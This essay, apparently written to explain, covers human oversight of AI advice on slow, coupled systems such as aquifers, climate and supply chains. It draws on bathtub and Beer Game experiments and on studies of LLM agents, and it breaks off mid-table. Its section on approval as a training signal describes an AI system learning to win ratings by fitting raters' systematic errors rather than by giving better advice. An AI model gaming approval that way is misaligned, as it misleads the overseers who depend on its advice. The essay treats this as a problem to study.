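# Human oversight of AI advice on complex systems that people cannot mentally simulate

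## What it takes to check advice about a changing system

In human oversight of AI advice, a person or public body (the overseer) decides whether to accept, reject or reward what an AI system recommends. AI systems can now recommend policies for supply chains, epidemics, fisheries and the climate, where the effects of a decision arrive late and then change the conditions that prompted it. Suppose an AI system recommends that a regional water authority halve the groundwater that farms may pump and keep that cap for fifty years. Farm incomes would drop in the first season. The benefit would start to show about twenty-five years later, when wells that would otherwise have run dry still work. By then, the official who signed the order has probably retired. How could that official tell, when signing, whether the advice is good?

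### Stocks, flows and feedback

The water in the aquifer is a stock: a quantity that accumulates over time. Rain seeping in and pumps drawing out are flows, the rates at which something enters or leaves a stock. One rule of accounting ties them together:

next stock = present stock + inflow − outflow

Suppose a household owes 10,000 dollars on a credit card and repays 500 a month. It puts 900 dollars of new spending on the card in the first month and cuts that spending by 100 dollars every month afterwards. Ignoring interest, the debt rises to 10,400 dollars, then 10,700, 10,900 and 11,000, even though spending is falling. It stops growing in the fifth month, when new spending reaches 500, and starts to fall in the sixth. *All models are wrong* (Sterman, 2002), a lecture on the study of complex systems, makes the same point about national debt, which grows even while deficits shrink. A stock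 rises whenever its inflow exceeds its outflow, even if the inflow is falling. Many highly educated people get this wrong, even when the stock is the water in a bathtub.

Interest adds a feedback loop, a chain of causes that returns to its start and either amplifies or dampens the first change. More debt brings more interest, which brings more debt. At 2 percent a month the rule becomes

next debt = present debt + 0.02 × present debt + new spending − repayment

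and the same household, making the same cuts, sees its debt climb for seven months and peak near 12,290 dollars. Modellers call an amplifying loop reinforcing and a dampening one balancing. *Applications of System Dynamics Models in Chronic Disease Prevention* illustrates both with a population, where births form a reinforcing loop (more people, more births) and deaths a balancing one.

A delay is the time between an action and its effect. Some delays come from accumulation. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* explains that stocks give a system inertia and memory, because a policy can usually change a stock only through its flows, and so only gradually. Other delays occur within the flows. Rain may take twenty years to seep down to the water table, in which case this year's inflow reflects the weather and land use of twenty years ago.

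The aquifer might hold 4,000 million cubic metres of water, with rain adding 60 million a year and farms pumping out 100 million. The stock would then fall by 40 million a year. If shallow wells fail once it drops to 3,000 million, they would fail in twenty-five years. If pumping were capped at 50 million a year, the stock would instead grow by 10 million a year. Anyone can check the arithmetic so far.

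But farmers respond. As the water table falls, lifting water costs more, so they pump less. This is a balancing loop. Under a cap, some may drill illegal wells, and the outflow rises again. Sterman calls this policy resistance, the tendency of a system's response to defeat the intervention, as when new roads bring more traffic. The aquifer and the farm economy are a coupled system, meaning that each changes the other, so nobody can predict either alone. The economy and the climate are also coupled, because the economy emits greenhouse gases that change the climate, and the changed climate slows the economy. That is why modellers built integrated assessment models, which join the two in one computer program.

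### Two ways to be wrong

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, having a person sign off on advice is useful only if they are more likely to approve good advice than bad.

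An overseer can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on human decisions with AI help, call these failures over-reliance and under-reliance. The definition they adopt for appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. They also explain why a high success rate can mislead. If 90 of an adviser's 100 recommendations are good, an official who signs all of them is right 90 times without checking any. A suspicious official might catch all ten bad ones but also reject forty good ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of overseers count both the errors they catch and the correct output they leave alone.

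Let *a* be the share of good advice that an overseer accepts and *b* the share of bad advice they accept. An overseer who accepts everything has *a* = *b* = 1, and one who rejects everything has *a* = *b* = 0. In both cases, the decision carries no information about whether the advice is good. Oversight starts to help when *a* exceeds *b*.

How strict the official should be depends on the stakes. If accepting good advice brings a gain *G* over rejecting it, and accepting bad advice brings a loss *L*, then accepting is better on average only when the probability that the advice is good exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). Where the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the official should be more than 90 percent sure. Doubt alone does not justify refusing, because rejecting a sound cap on pumping lets the aquifer lose another 40 million cubic metres every year, and *G* includes that water.

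Such a probability would come from cues that something is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which overseers gather these cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. The cues must be available, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Hidden or late cues make this harder, and the water authority's most informative cue, the state of the wells, arrives decades late. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

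### Four checks and what each one needs

An official has four possible sources of evidence about the cap: their own prediction, the adviser's reasoning or model, the eventual outcome, and the adviser's record.

To predict the result independently of the adviser, the official must know the system well enough to work out what it will do. Pencil and paper are enough for one stock with known flows. Once the problem includes farmers' reactions, crop prices and a twenty-year seepage delay, the official must rely on mental simulation, which is working out in one's head how a system will change over time. Sterman counts the inability to do this for complex nonlinear systems among the most fundamental limits on human thinking. He recommends a formal computer model tested against data, which helps, but somebody then has to inspect the model the official relies on.

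Inspecting a model requires access to it and its documentation, the means to rerun it, and a person who knows what to look for. One standard test is whether the units match on both sides of every equation. Another is whether the model behaves sensibly under extreme conditions. If an aquifer model's wells still flow after several centuries of pumping with rainfall and every other inflow set to zero, the model is creating water from nothing. A third is whether the conclusions hold when modellers change what the model includes. Sterman reports that modellers rarely test these boundary choices, though results usually depend far more on them than on the exact value of any coefficient.

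Omissions are the hardest errors to find by reading a model. Sterman's example is the energy economist Morris Adelman, who held in 1993 that minerals would never run out because investment keeps adding to proven reserves. In a diagram of this argument, reserves fill from an endless source. Yet every barrel that explorers add to proven reserves leaves one barrel fewer to discover. The diagram omits the stock of undiscovered oil, and a reviewer who checked every equation could miss this because the equations themselves are calculated correctly. Passing every test doesn't make a model true either. Sterman holds that all models are simplifications and therefore wrong in some respect, so a test can only establish whether a model is useful for a given purpose.

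One way to check advice is to wait for the outcome, and in much of science this works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) observes that whole fields have held mistaken views, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief that an invisible medium carried light, and that repeated testing eventually corrected many of them. But waiting works only if the results arrive in time to change the decision, people can survive the mistakes, and there is some idea of what would have happened otherwise. If the aquifer is fuller in 2076, the cap may have worked or the region may have had wet decades, and there is no second aquifer with the same weather and no cap to compare it with. Sterman argues that people cannot learn without knowing the results of their actions, and that where those results take years or centuries, simulation may be the only way to discover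 how the system works.

The remaining option is to check the adviser's record. An overseer can trust an adviser without following its reasoning, as patients trust surgeons, provided that somebody has scored its past advice on comparable problems and that the adviser has not changed since. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* borrows the idea of calibrated trust from research on automation, meaning trust that matches a system's actual reliability in the situation at hand. An AI system may have an excellent record on next month's water demand, but someone must still judge how far that record applies to a fifty-year cap, and no AI system has a fifty-year record of any kind. Developers also replace their systems often, so part of any record belongs to an earlier system.

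### Why a proof is easier to check than a policy

An adviser's greater knowledge does not by itself make its advice hard to check. AI systems produce mathematical proofs that few people could follow, but Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, provides a good way to check them. Someone writes the proof as computer code, and the program verifies that every step follows. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes the problem Lean addresses as a bottleneck of trust, since no mathematician can personally verify everything that colleagues produce.

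Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, explains what work remains for people. Lean checks the proof of a statement, but a human must check that the statement is the intended one. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code, and in around 38 of those the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. Reading the statement can also be laborious. In one AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Still, when Anthropic generated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the blogger needed a 96-core machine to compile it but did not need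 to follow the argument line by line.

A fifty-year policy has no such checker. A computer can confirm that a model of the aquifer satisfies the accounting rule and that the recommended cap follows from the model's assumptions, but it cannot confirm from the code that rain will keep adding 60 million cubic metres a year or that farmers will obey the cap. People also disagree about what should be proved, because deciding what is "good for the region" means weighing this decade's farm incomes against the water supply of people not yet born. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success, as mathematical proof does, and "fuzzy" if they don't. The worst case is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is also systematically flawed, and there are strong grounds for putting advice about slow, coupled systems in that category.

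### Approval as a training signal

Overseers accept or reject finished advice, and developers also use human ratings of an AI system's answers to train it. Training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely, so if raters consistently make the same mistake, the system learns it.

Suppose officials rate two plans for the aquifer. One keeps pumping at today's 100 million cubic metres a year, and the other cuts it to 60 million, the amount that rain puts back. Officials who assume that steady pumping keeps the water level steady will prefer the first plan, because it costs the farms nothing. But that plan removes 40 million cubic metres a year more than rain replaces. After training on many such ratings, the adviser recommends steady pumping, and officials who share the mistaken assumption approve. This can happen without anyone lying or the adviser having a hidden aim. Training rewards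 approval, which depends on both the quality of the advice and the raters' mistakes, so a system can raise its score either by giving better advice or by giving advice that fits those mistakes.

Careless, random mistakes do less harm because they tend to cancel out over many ratings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that training tolerates some noise in the judgements, but that wrongly accepting an answer is generally more damaging than wrongly rejecting one. Consistent wrongful rejections tend to slow learning, while consistent wrongful acceptances give the system an error to exploit, and its progress can stall or collapse. Bowkis and colleagues add that the pressure to win approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A later review by similar people is therefore a weak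 safeguard.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. The term comes from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, where it meant making effective use of limited human supervision in training. One approach splits a hard question into parts that a person can judge; another, debate, has AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. If the aquifer question were split up, an official might check the rainfall estimate, the crop forecast and the pumping costs separately and find each reasonable, even though all three rest on the same assumption about the future climate and would fail together if that assumption were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can handle evidence correlated in this way. The methods also remain largely untried in AI development. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026),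 in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

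## How people misjudge accumulation in the bathtub and carbon dioxide tests

Psychologists can reproduce the mistake about steady pumping in ten minutes with a sheet of paper. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, call it stock-flow failure, the common inability to infer how a stock will change from its inflow and outflow. Most of their test problems have only one stock, one inflow and one outflow, so they are far easier than any question on which a water authority would want an AI system's advice. If overseers can't solve these problems, they are unlikely to be able to check a fifty-year pumping cap by predicting its result themselves.

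### Drawing the water in a bathtub

Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000), in *Bathtub Dynamics*, tested students in an introductory course at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Most were MBA students, more than half had a background in engineering, computing, mathematics or science, and essentially all had studied calculus. They saw a graph of water flowing into and out of a tub that held 100 litres at the start, and had about ten minutes to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. Some students got the same numbers in a story about a company's cash balance. The students were not paid or graded.

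In the easier version, the drain removes a constant 50 litres a minute, while the tap switches between 75 and 25 litres a minute every four minutes. The tub therefore gains 25 litres a minute until it holds 200 litres, then loses water at the same rate for the next four minutes. In the harder version, the inflow follows a sawtooth pattern, falling steadily from 100 litres a minute to zero by minute 4 and rising back to 100 by minute 8. The drain still removes 50 litres a minute. Although the inflow falls from the start, it exceeds the outflow until minute 2, so the water keeps rising until then and peaks at 150 litres. It then falls to a low of 50 litres at minute 6.

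Booth Sweeney marked the drawings against seven criteria for the easier version and eight for the harder sawtooth version, such as whether the level rises whenever inflow exceeds outflow and whether its peaks come at the right time. Students met an average of 77 percent of the criteria on the easier version (83 for the bathtub story, 69 for the cash story) and 48 percent on the sawtooth. Only 47 percent of the sawtooth group showed the level rising when inflow exceeded outflow, compared with 80 percent on the easier version. One student with a doctorate in physics wrote the correct equations in the margin and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

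Cronin and colleagues later wrote that fewer than half of the students in this study answered correctly. That is accurate for the sawtooth version but understates how well students did on the easier version, where most got most things right. The difference matters for oversight because it suggests that people can cope when flows are constant but make mistakes once the flows start to change.

The same pattern appeared in Germany. Kapmeier (2004), in *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions*, gave the easier bathtub problem and a sawtooth cash problem to three groups in Stuttgart. Two university groups averaged 83 percent on the bathtub problem, the same as at MIT, and a more international business-school group averaged 65. All three did worse on the sawtooth problem, averaging 42, 52 and 34 percent. One student with an engineering background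 drew two answers to the bathtub problem, a correct one labeled "linear behavior" and another labeled "system behavior" that included delays the problem had never mentioned. Apparently the student added the delays because he or she knew that real systems have them.

### What Cronin and colleagues ruled out

People may understand accumulation but answer wrongly because of something in the test itself. Cronin and colleagues tested the likely reasons one at a time, mostly with a problem about a department store. A graph shows how many people enter and leave the store in each of 30 minutes. Two questions test whether participants can read the graph: when did the most people enter, and when did the most leave? Two more test whether they understand the stock, which is the number of people inside: when were the most people in the store, and when were the fewest?

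Both questions about how many people are in the store can be answered from the graph without arithmetic. More people enter than leave until minute 13, when the two lines cross, and more leave than enter after that, so the store is fullest at minute 13. The area between the lines is twice as large after that point as before it, so the store is emptiest at the end. Of 173 students in a graduate course at MIT, 96 percent could say when the most people entered, but only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest.

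People may do badly because sixty data points are too many to add up, or because the graph confuses them. To test this, the researchers cut the problem to 12 minutes with smaller numbers and gave it to 271 students as a line graph, a bar graph, a table or a paragraph of text. With the line graph, 52 percent found the fullest minute and 41 percent the emptiest, which is not significantly better than before. Students given tables or text did no better than those given graphs. Those given the bar graph did best, at 69 and 55 percent, but their lead over the line graph group could have been due to chance.

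People also did poorly when the setting was familiar. Forty-seven undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University saw the original data presented as a store, a bathtub, or the changing distance between two cars. Overall, 28 and 26 percent answered the two stock questions correctly, and the bathtub group did no better than the rest. This is the weakest of the experiments, though, because only 13 people had the bathtub story, so it could have missed a sizeable benefit.

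Another experiment tested whether people did poorly because they lacked motivation. Thirty-two undergraduates at George Mason University could leave as soon as they had answered everything correctly, and otherwise had to stay for an hour. On their first try, 16 and 13 percent got the two stock questions right, no better than 37 students without the incentive. The experimenter then marked the wrong answers and asked people to try again. Of the 27 who had missed the minute when the stock was highest, four found it on the second attempt. By the end of the hour, 81 percent had found it. Some of the later correct answers may have come from elimination, since each marking ruled out one option. Many participants expressed disbelief when told their answers were wrong.

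This is perhaps the most worrying result of the series for an overseer. The students could get immediate, certain feedback as often as they liked, which the official who signs the pumping cap will not be able to do.

Finally, the researchers tried a direct reminder. They asked 37 students to imagine an empty store that ten people enter and five people leave every minute, and to write down how many are inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25. Eighteen students got it wrong, most of them by writing 5, 5, 5, 5, 5. The exercise seemed to help slightly with the standard questions that followed. Of the students who did it, 27 percent identified the minute when the most people were in the store, against 8 percent of similar students who had not done it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. About half of those who had done the exercise correctly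 identified that minute, and none of those who had got it wrong did. Cronin and colleagues conclude that many people lack the principle of accumulation, rather than just forgetting to apply it.

### The correlation heuristic

People usually use the correlation heuristic instead, assuming that a stock moves like its inflow or its net flow (inflow minus outflow). In the department store problem, 29 percent of the MIT students said the store was fullest at minute 8, when it was filling fastest.

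Cronin and colleagues had another 282 MIT students draw the number of people in the store over time, given one of eight patterns of inflow and outflow. Overall, 54 percent drew a line with the right general shape. The figure ranged from 83 percent when both flows were constant to 19 percent when the inflow rose along an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 percent copied the shape of the inflow or net flow exactly.

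The heuristic isn't stupid. If the net inflow grows exponentially, as e^(gt), then the stock it builds up is

stock = e^(gt) / g

which is the same curve multiplied by a constant. Cronin and colleagues point out that many economic quantities do have strong exponential trends, and they count greenhouse gas emissions among them. They call the heuristic's success in such cases an accident. It is an unfortunate one for policy. An official who has watched emissions and concentrations climb together for thirty years has seen the heuristic work every year, and it stops working when somebody bends the emissions curve, which is when the official needs it to be right.

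A larger panel of overseers may not help either. On the S-shaped pattern, about 72 percent of all the students drew a path that copied the flow. Suppose three people like these students vote between a correct forecast and one that copies the inflow, and they judge forecasts the way they draw them. If their errors are independent, the majority will choose the wrong forecast about 80 percent of the time, more often than one person would alone.

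### The carbon dioxide problem

In experiments published in 2007, Sterman and Booth Sweeney applied the bathtub analogy to the climate, with the atmosphere as the tub, emissions as the tap, and the oceans and plants that absorb carbon dioxide as the drain. Cronin and colleagues, summarising the results, report that the vast majority of adults thought greenhouse gas concentrations follow the same pattern as emissions, and so concluded that concentrations could stabilise while emissions still exceeded removal. Emissions were then roughly double the rate of removal, so a modest cut would have slowed the rise in concentrations without stopping it.

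Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 1,000 units of carbon dioxide, emissions add 40 units a year, and natural processes remove 20. A government then cuts annual emissions by one unit each year until they reach 30, and holds them there.

| Year | Emissions | Removal | Added that year | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 20 | 19 | 1,019 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 1,085 |
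| 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1,145 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1,245 |

Emissions have fallen by a quarter, and the stock still grows by 10 units a year. It stops growing only when emissions reach 20. (Real removal changes as the concentration changes. That alters the numbers but not the rule.)

Suppose the government has two AI advisers. One recommends the cut to 30 and predicts that the concentration will then level off. The other recommends a cut to 20 and warns that the concentration will keep rising until emissions fall that far. An overseer who relies on the correlation heuristic will find the first forecast natural and the second alarmist. The first plan is also cheaper, so the overseer accepts the bad advice and rejects the good. On questions like this one, the overseer accepts a smaller share of good advice than of bad, so the government would do better by choosing at random.

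Waiting for the outcome might not correct this mistake. Suppose the government adopts the second plan after all. Ten years into the cuts, the stock is higher than when they began, as the second adviser predicted. But an official who expected the stock to fall along with emissions may misread the rise as evidence that the cuts have failed, and cancel them.

### Whether teaching helps

General education helps little, and experience has mixed effects. Booth Sweeney and Sterman found that students with technical backgrounds did somewhat better on the easier bathtub problem, but not reliably on the others. Many of the students had played the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise in which delays also cause errors. The players scored 46 percent on a related problem about a factory, against 33 percent for those who hadn't played, but they had no advantage on the bathtub problems. The researchers suspect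 that the players remembered production swinging up and down in the game, since a drawing full of swings meets several of the marking criteria for the factory problem.

Teaching the subject directly works better. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman gave 167 MIT students the eight drawing problems after eight sessions of a half-term course. Two sessions and one homework assignment were entirely about stocks and flows. He compared the results with those of the previous year's class, who had done the same problems on their first day.

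| Flow pattern | Wrong without training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant net flow | 21% | 15% |
| Net flow changing in a straight line | 46% | 15% |
| Net flow changing along a curve | 64% | 41% |
| All patterns | 46% | 25% |

The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell from 33 to 13 percent. This is good evidence that a short course helps, though it comes from comparing two classes to which students were not randomly assigned. The classes had similar backgrounds, and students' understanding at the start of the course did not predict who would do well at the end, so it is less likely that those who did well were already able when they started.

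It is much less clear whether the skill carries over to new problems. The trained students had not seen the drawing problems before, so they did apply what they had learned to a new exercise. But the exercise was about flows into a stock, and they did it in the classroom where they had just studied flows. Sterman leaves open whether they would still recognise a stock a year later, or outside the course, where nothing prompts them to look for one.

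The earlier studies that Sterman reviews give only limited evidence that training helps. After Kainz and Ossimitz taught a 90-minute crash course, scores on the easier bathtub problem rose from 36 to 54 percent, but the second test was nearly the same as the first, and 30 of the 94 students never took it. Pala and Vennix ran three experiments with students of system dynamics (the study of systems through their stocks, flows and feedback). The students improved on the department store problem, did worse than before on the factory problem, and showed no significant gain on the carbon dioxide problem. The carbon dioxide result matters most here because governments might take an AI system's advice on systems like the climate.

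A short course as a safeguard would still take only a few weeks of an official's time, which is little compared with the fifty years of groundwater at stake. But a quarter of Sterman's students, who were unusually strong in mathematics, still got a system with a single stock wrong after the course.

### Drawing a path and recognising one

An obvious objection to applying these findings to oversight is that people taking the tests have to work out how a stock changes over time, while an overseer only has to recognise whether an adviser's answer is right. Many people can spot errors in work they could not have produced themselves.

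For accumulation, checking an answer is much easier than deriving it. An overseer who has the flows and a proposed path for the stock can check at each point on the graph whether more is coming in than going out. If so, the stock must be rising there. This requires no simulation. Cronin and colleagues also found the visual part trivial. All 12 support staff members they asked at MIT's business school correctly identified the larger of the two areas in the department store graph.

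But that check works only for people who know to make it. The experiments suggest that participants failed because they believed a stock should look like its inflow, not because the sums were too long. Showing them a finished path would spare them the sums, but a person with this belief would check the path by seeing whether it looks like the inflow, and would therefore reject the correct path and accept the wrong one.

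The factory problem offers some indirect evidence. A factory keeps 50,000 units in its warehouse and makes and ships 10,000 a week. Orders jump to 11,000 a week, and production takes four weeks to respond. The warehouse loses 4,000 units in the meantime, so production must exceed orders for a while to refill it. Booth Sweeney and Sterman had 109 students draw both production and the contents of the warehouse. Ninety percent drew warehouse contents that were inconsistent with the production they had drawn. One student showed the warehouse immediately jumping to 55,000 units, although production in the same drawing never exceeded orders. These students could see both curves and did not correct the contradiction, but nobody had asked them to look for contradictions, and they were short of time.

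Booth Sweeney and Sterman also describe a real case in which officials had a finished path to judge. US government surveys showed the number of people who had *ever* used cocaine dropping sharply from the late 1980s. Only death can reduce this stock, since nobody can go back to never having tried the drug. In 1993 the modeller Jack Homer showed that the number could not have fallen that fast even with no new users. By his estimate it had probably passed 60 million by 1995, while the government's figure was about 25 million. According to Booth Sweeney and Sterman, nobody in the drug policy establishment had pointed this out before, and the administration of George H. W. Bush had cited the surveys as proof that its war on drugs was working. The case shows that motivated experts can overlook an impossible trend for years and that one person who applies the accounting rule can catch it, but a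 single case picked to make a point can't show how often officials miss such things.

In a simple direct test, researchers could show people the flows and a proposed path, which would be correct for half of them and a copy of the inflow for the rest, and count how often each group accepts it. They could then add a one-sentence explanation from the adviser and see whether the answers change. There is some reason to hope they would, since Cronin and colleagues compare stock-flow failure to an insight problem, which is hard until one sees the right way to frame it and easy afterwards. The students who refused to believe they were wrong had been told only that they were wrong, not why. Some researchers have started to study evaluation more directly. The International System Dynamics Conference's *Conference Proceedings* (2026) list a paper by Amin Azad and Hazhir Rahmandad on how a startup's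 presentation of its financial projections affects people's evaluation of them, which is closer to an overseer's job than the bathtub test is.

### AI agents with two stocks to manage

An AI adviser might share the weakness it is supposed to make up for, since its developers train it largely on what people have written. Strohhecker and Leyer (2026) report a pilot test of this in *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?* People and ChatGPT agents played a production manager in an online simulation. Material passes through two stocks in a row, and the manager controls only how fast it enters. The manager makes one decision a day for 25 days, trying to make the output match a target.

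Little's law states that the amount of material inside a steady process equals the rate of flow multiplied by the time the material spends inside. If the target is 100 units a day and a unit takes six days to pass through, the process has to hold 600 units. A manager who starts with 400 and feeds in 100 a day has matched the inflow to the target, as the correlation heuristic would suggest, but this does not supply the missing 200 units. The output may take a long time to reach 100 a day. A better manager feeds in extra at first and then reduces the inflow.

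The ChatGPT agents outperformed the people, but both did poorly compared with a simple decision rule (a fixed formula for what to do in each state) that takes Little's law into account. Strohhecker and Leyer suggest that companies might do better to look for specialised tools than rely on general chatbots for this kind of work. The pilot appeared as a conference abstract without model versions, participant numbers or scores, so it doesn't show how large the agents' lead was or how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

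Even so, the ranking is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee such a system by comparing it with human performance. An overseer who saw only that the agents beat the people would have grounds to trust them, even though the agents managed poorly, which became clear only when they were compared with the formula. Somebody can write such a formula for a process with two stocks, but nobody has one that is known to be right for an aquifer with farmers who respond to the price of pumping.

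## How people and AI agents handle delays in the Beer Game

In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise that MIT has used for more than sixty years, people manage a stock when supplies arrive weeks after they order them. In the bathtub problems, by contrast, water arrives as soon as the tap opens, and the person drawing the curve controls nothing. The Beer Game's rules fit on a page, everyone agrees on what counts as a good result, and a computer can play it repeatedly. An overseer will seldom get better conditions for testing an AI system that has to deal with delays.

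### Four companies and one decision a week

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, each player decides only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew. Beer arrives at least four weeks after an order (three at the factory), and later if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs its owner 50 cents a week, and a case that a player owes but can't yet deliver costs a dollar a week. The team tries to keep the four companies' total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

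In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working paper behind a well-known 1989 article, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, from MIT undergraduates to senior executives. Each company in the supply chain began with 12 cases in stock. The only outside disturbance was a rise in customer demand from four cases a week to eight in week 5, which lasted until the game stopped at around week 36.

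That one step made the teams' orders and stocks swing widely. Retailers' stocks fell first, then those of companies further up the chain, and players ordered more as their stocks ran down. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, so a rise of four cases in customer demand became a rise of 28 at the factory. The companies' worst backlogs averaged 35 cases. A few weeks later the delayed beer arrived, and their stocks peaked at an average of 40. The tendency of orders to swing more widely at each stage away from the customer is called the bullwhip effect.

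The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a benchmark, a fixed ordering rule that used only the information players had. Sterman chose the rule's settings by simulating the game with its actual demand, so the benchmark had the advantage of hindsight. However, he discarded 37 of his 48 games because of bookkeeping errors, and these were slightly more common in the costliest games, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than most.

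### Forgetting the beer that is on its way

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player's decisions:

order = *L* + *α* × (*S′* − *S* − *β* × *SL*), or zero if this is negative

Here *L* is the number of cases the player expects the customer to order, and *S* is the player's stock minus any backlog. *SL* is the supply line, the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. *S′* is the target, which covers the stock the player wants plus whatever part of the supply line the player counts. *α* is the fraction of a shortfall that the player tries to make up each week. *β* is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account, ranging from 0 for a player who ignores orders until they arrive to 1 for a player who counts them all. On average, the rule explained 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders.

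Suppose customers buy four cases every week, deliveries take four weeks, and the stock is 12 cases below target. Two players each try to make up the whole shortfall at once (*α* = 1), but only one counts the supply line.

| Week | Stock against target, supply line ignored | Order | Stock against target, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 16 |
| 2 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 4 |
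| 3 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 4 |
| 4 | −12 | 16 | −12 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 8 | +36 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 18 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 21 | −12 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

The player who ignores the supply line sees the same shortfall for four weeks and orders 12 extra cases each week, 48 in total, when 12 would be enough. By week 8 the stock is 36 cases above target. The player then orders nothing until the surplus is gone, forgetting that nothing is on its way, so by week 21 the stock is 12 cases short again. Customers buy four cases every week throughout. Sterman compares this mistake to ordering another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

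His players had an average *β* of 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of their supply line, whereas the benchmark rule counted all of it. One factory manager with a *β* of zero raised production from 4 to 50 cases when the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20. The delays tempt players to overorder but don't force them to. Another factory manager, who counted the whole supply line, kept the swing in production slightly smaller than the swing in the distributor's orders, which peaked at 50.

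After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases. They blamed the customers, many wanted better forecasts, and some strongly disbelieved the true figures. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to judge an adviser by waiting for the outcome, because the players had seen about 36 weeks of outcomes and most still misidentified the cause of their problems. An overseer who reasoned the same way would replace the forecaster and keep the faulty ordering rule.

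### Swings that remain when demand is known

Sterman's players had an excuse because demand doubled without notice and they could not know whether it would rise again. Croson and Donohue (2006) removed that excuse in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*. They told 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers were equally likely to buy any whole number of cases from zero to eight each week, and kept this written on the board. They also eliminated the other usual business explanations for the bullwhip effect: batch ordering, price changes and competition for scarce goods. Under these conditions, the best policy is for each company to order exactly what its own customer just ordered, so swings in orders should not grow from one company to the next.

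Swings in orders grew at 82 percent of the links between companies, and all 44 players gave less weight to stock they had ordered but not yet received than to stock they had on hand. In an informal session with logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, the swings were smaller, but 15 of 16 people made the same mistake.

Croson and Donohue then gave another 44 students a live chart of all four companies' stocks. Forty-two of them still gave too little weight to the supply line, but the variance of orders fell by about half among distributors and by 37 percent among factories, perhaps because these players could now see their customers' shortages coming.

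The benefit of sharing stock information is less certain than it first looked. *Replication Report* (Katok, Hyndman and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for two university laboratories to repeat the test, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. When players could see each other's stocks, the median variance of orders fell from 30.9 to 19.8 in Madison, a statistically significant drop. In Dallas it fell from 20.5 to 17.6, which could be due to chance.

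The mean is a poor guide to a typical game in the Dallas figures. Without shared information, the median variance was about 20, but the mean was 8,434 because a few players' orders swung enormously. Jiang and colleagues had AI agents built on DeepSeek and OpenAI models play the same game. The agents also produced a bullwhip effect, but in this comparison they were far less prone to extreme behaviour than the people. Their median variances were between 12 and 23, and their mean variances were between 29 and 58.

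### AI agents against student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a separate AI agent in charge of each company and compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. In the best configuration, the agents' average costs were up to 80 percent lower than the students'. These agents ran on Qwen-3 4B, a small model with downloadable weights, and had improved instructions, a spending limit and a central coordinator that shared selected data. Without these additions, the same model still cut costs by 77 percent. GPT-4o mini, an older model, had costs roughly twice the students' when it played without help.

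Students are a weak basis for comparison, though, as were the people in the ChatGPT pilot with two stocks. If the student teams did as badly as Sterman's, agents that cut costs by 80 percent would still have costs twice the benchmark. This is only a rough estimate because the two experiments differed in length and other details.

Long and colleagues also ran each set of agents through 30 games with identical demand, rules and instructions. The results varied widely:

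| Model, without additions | Average cost | Cost of worst game | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
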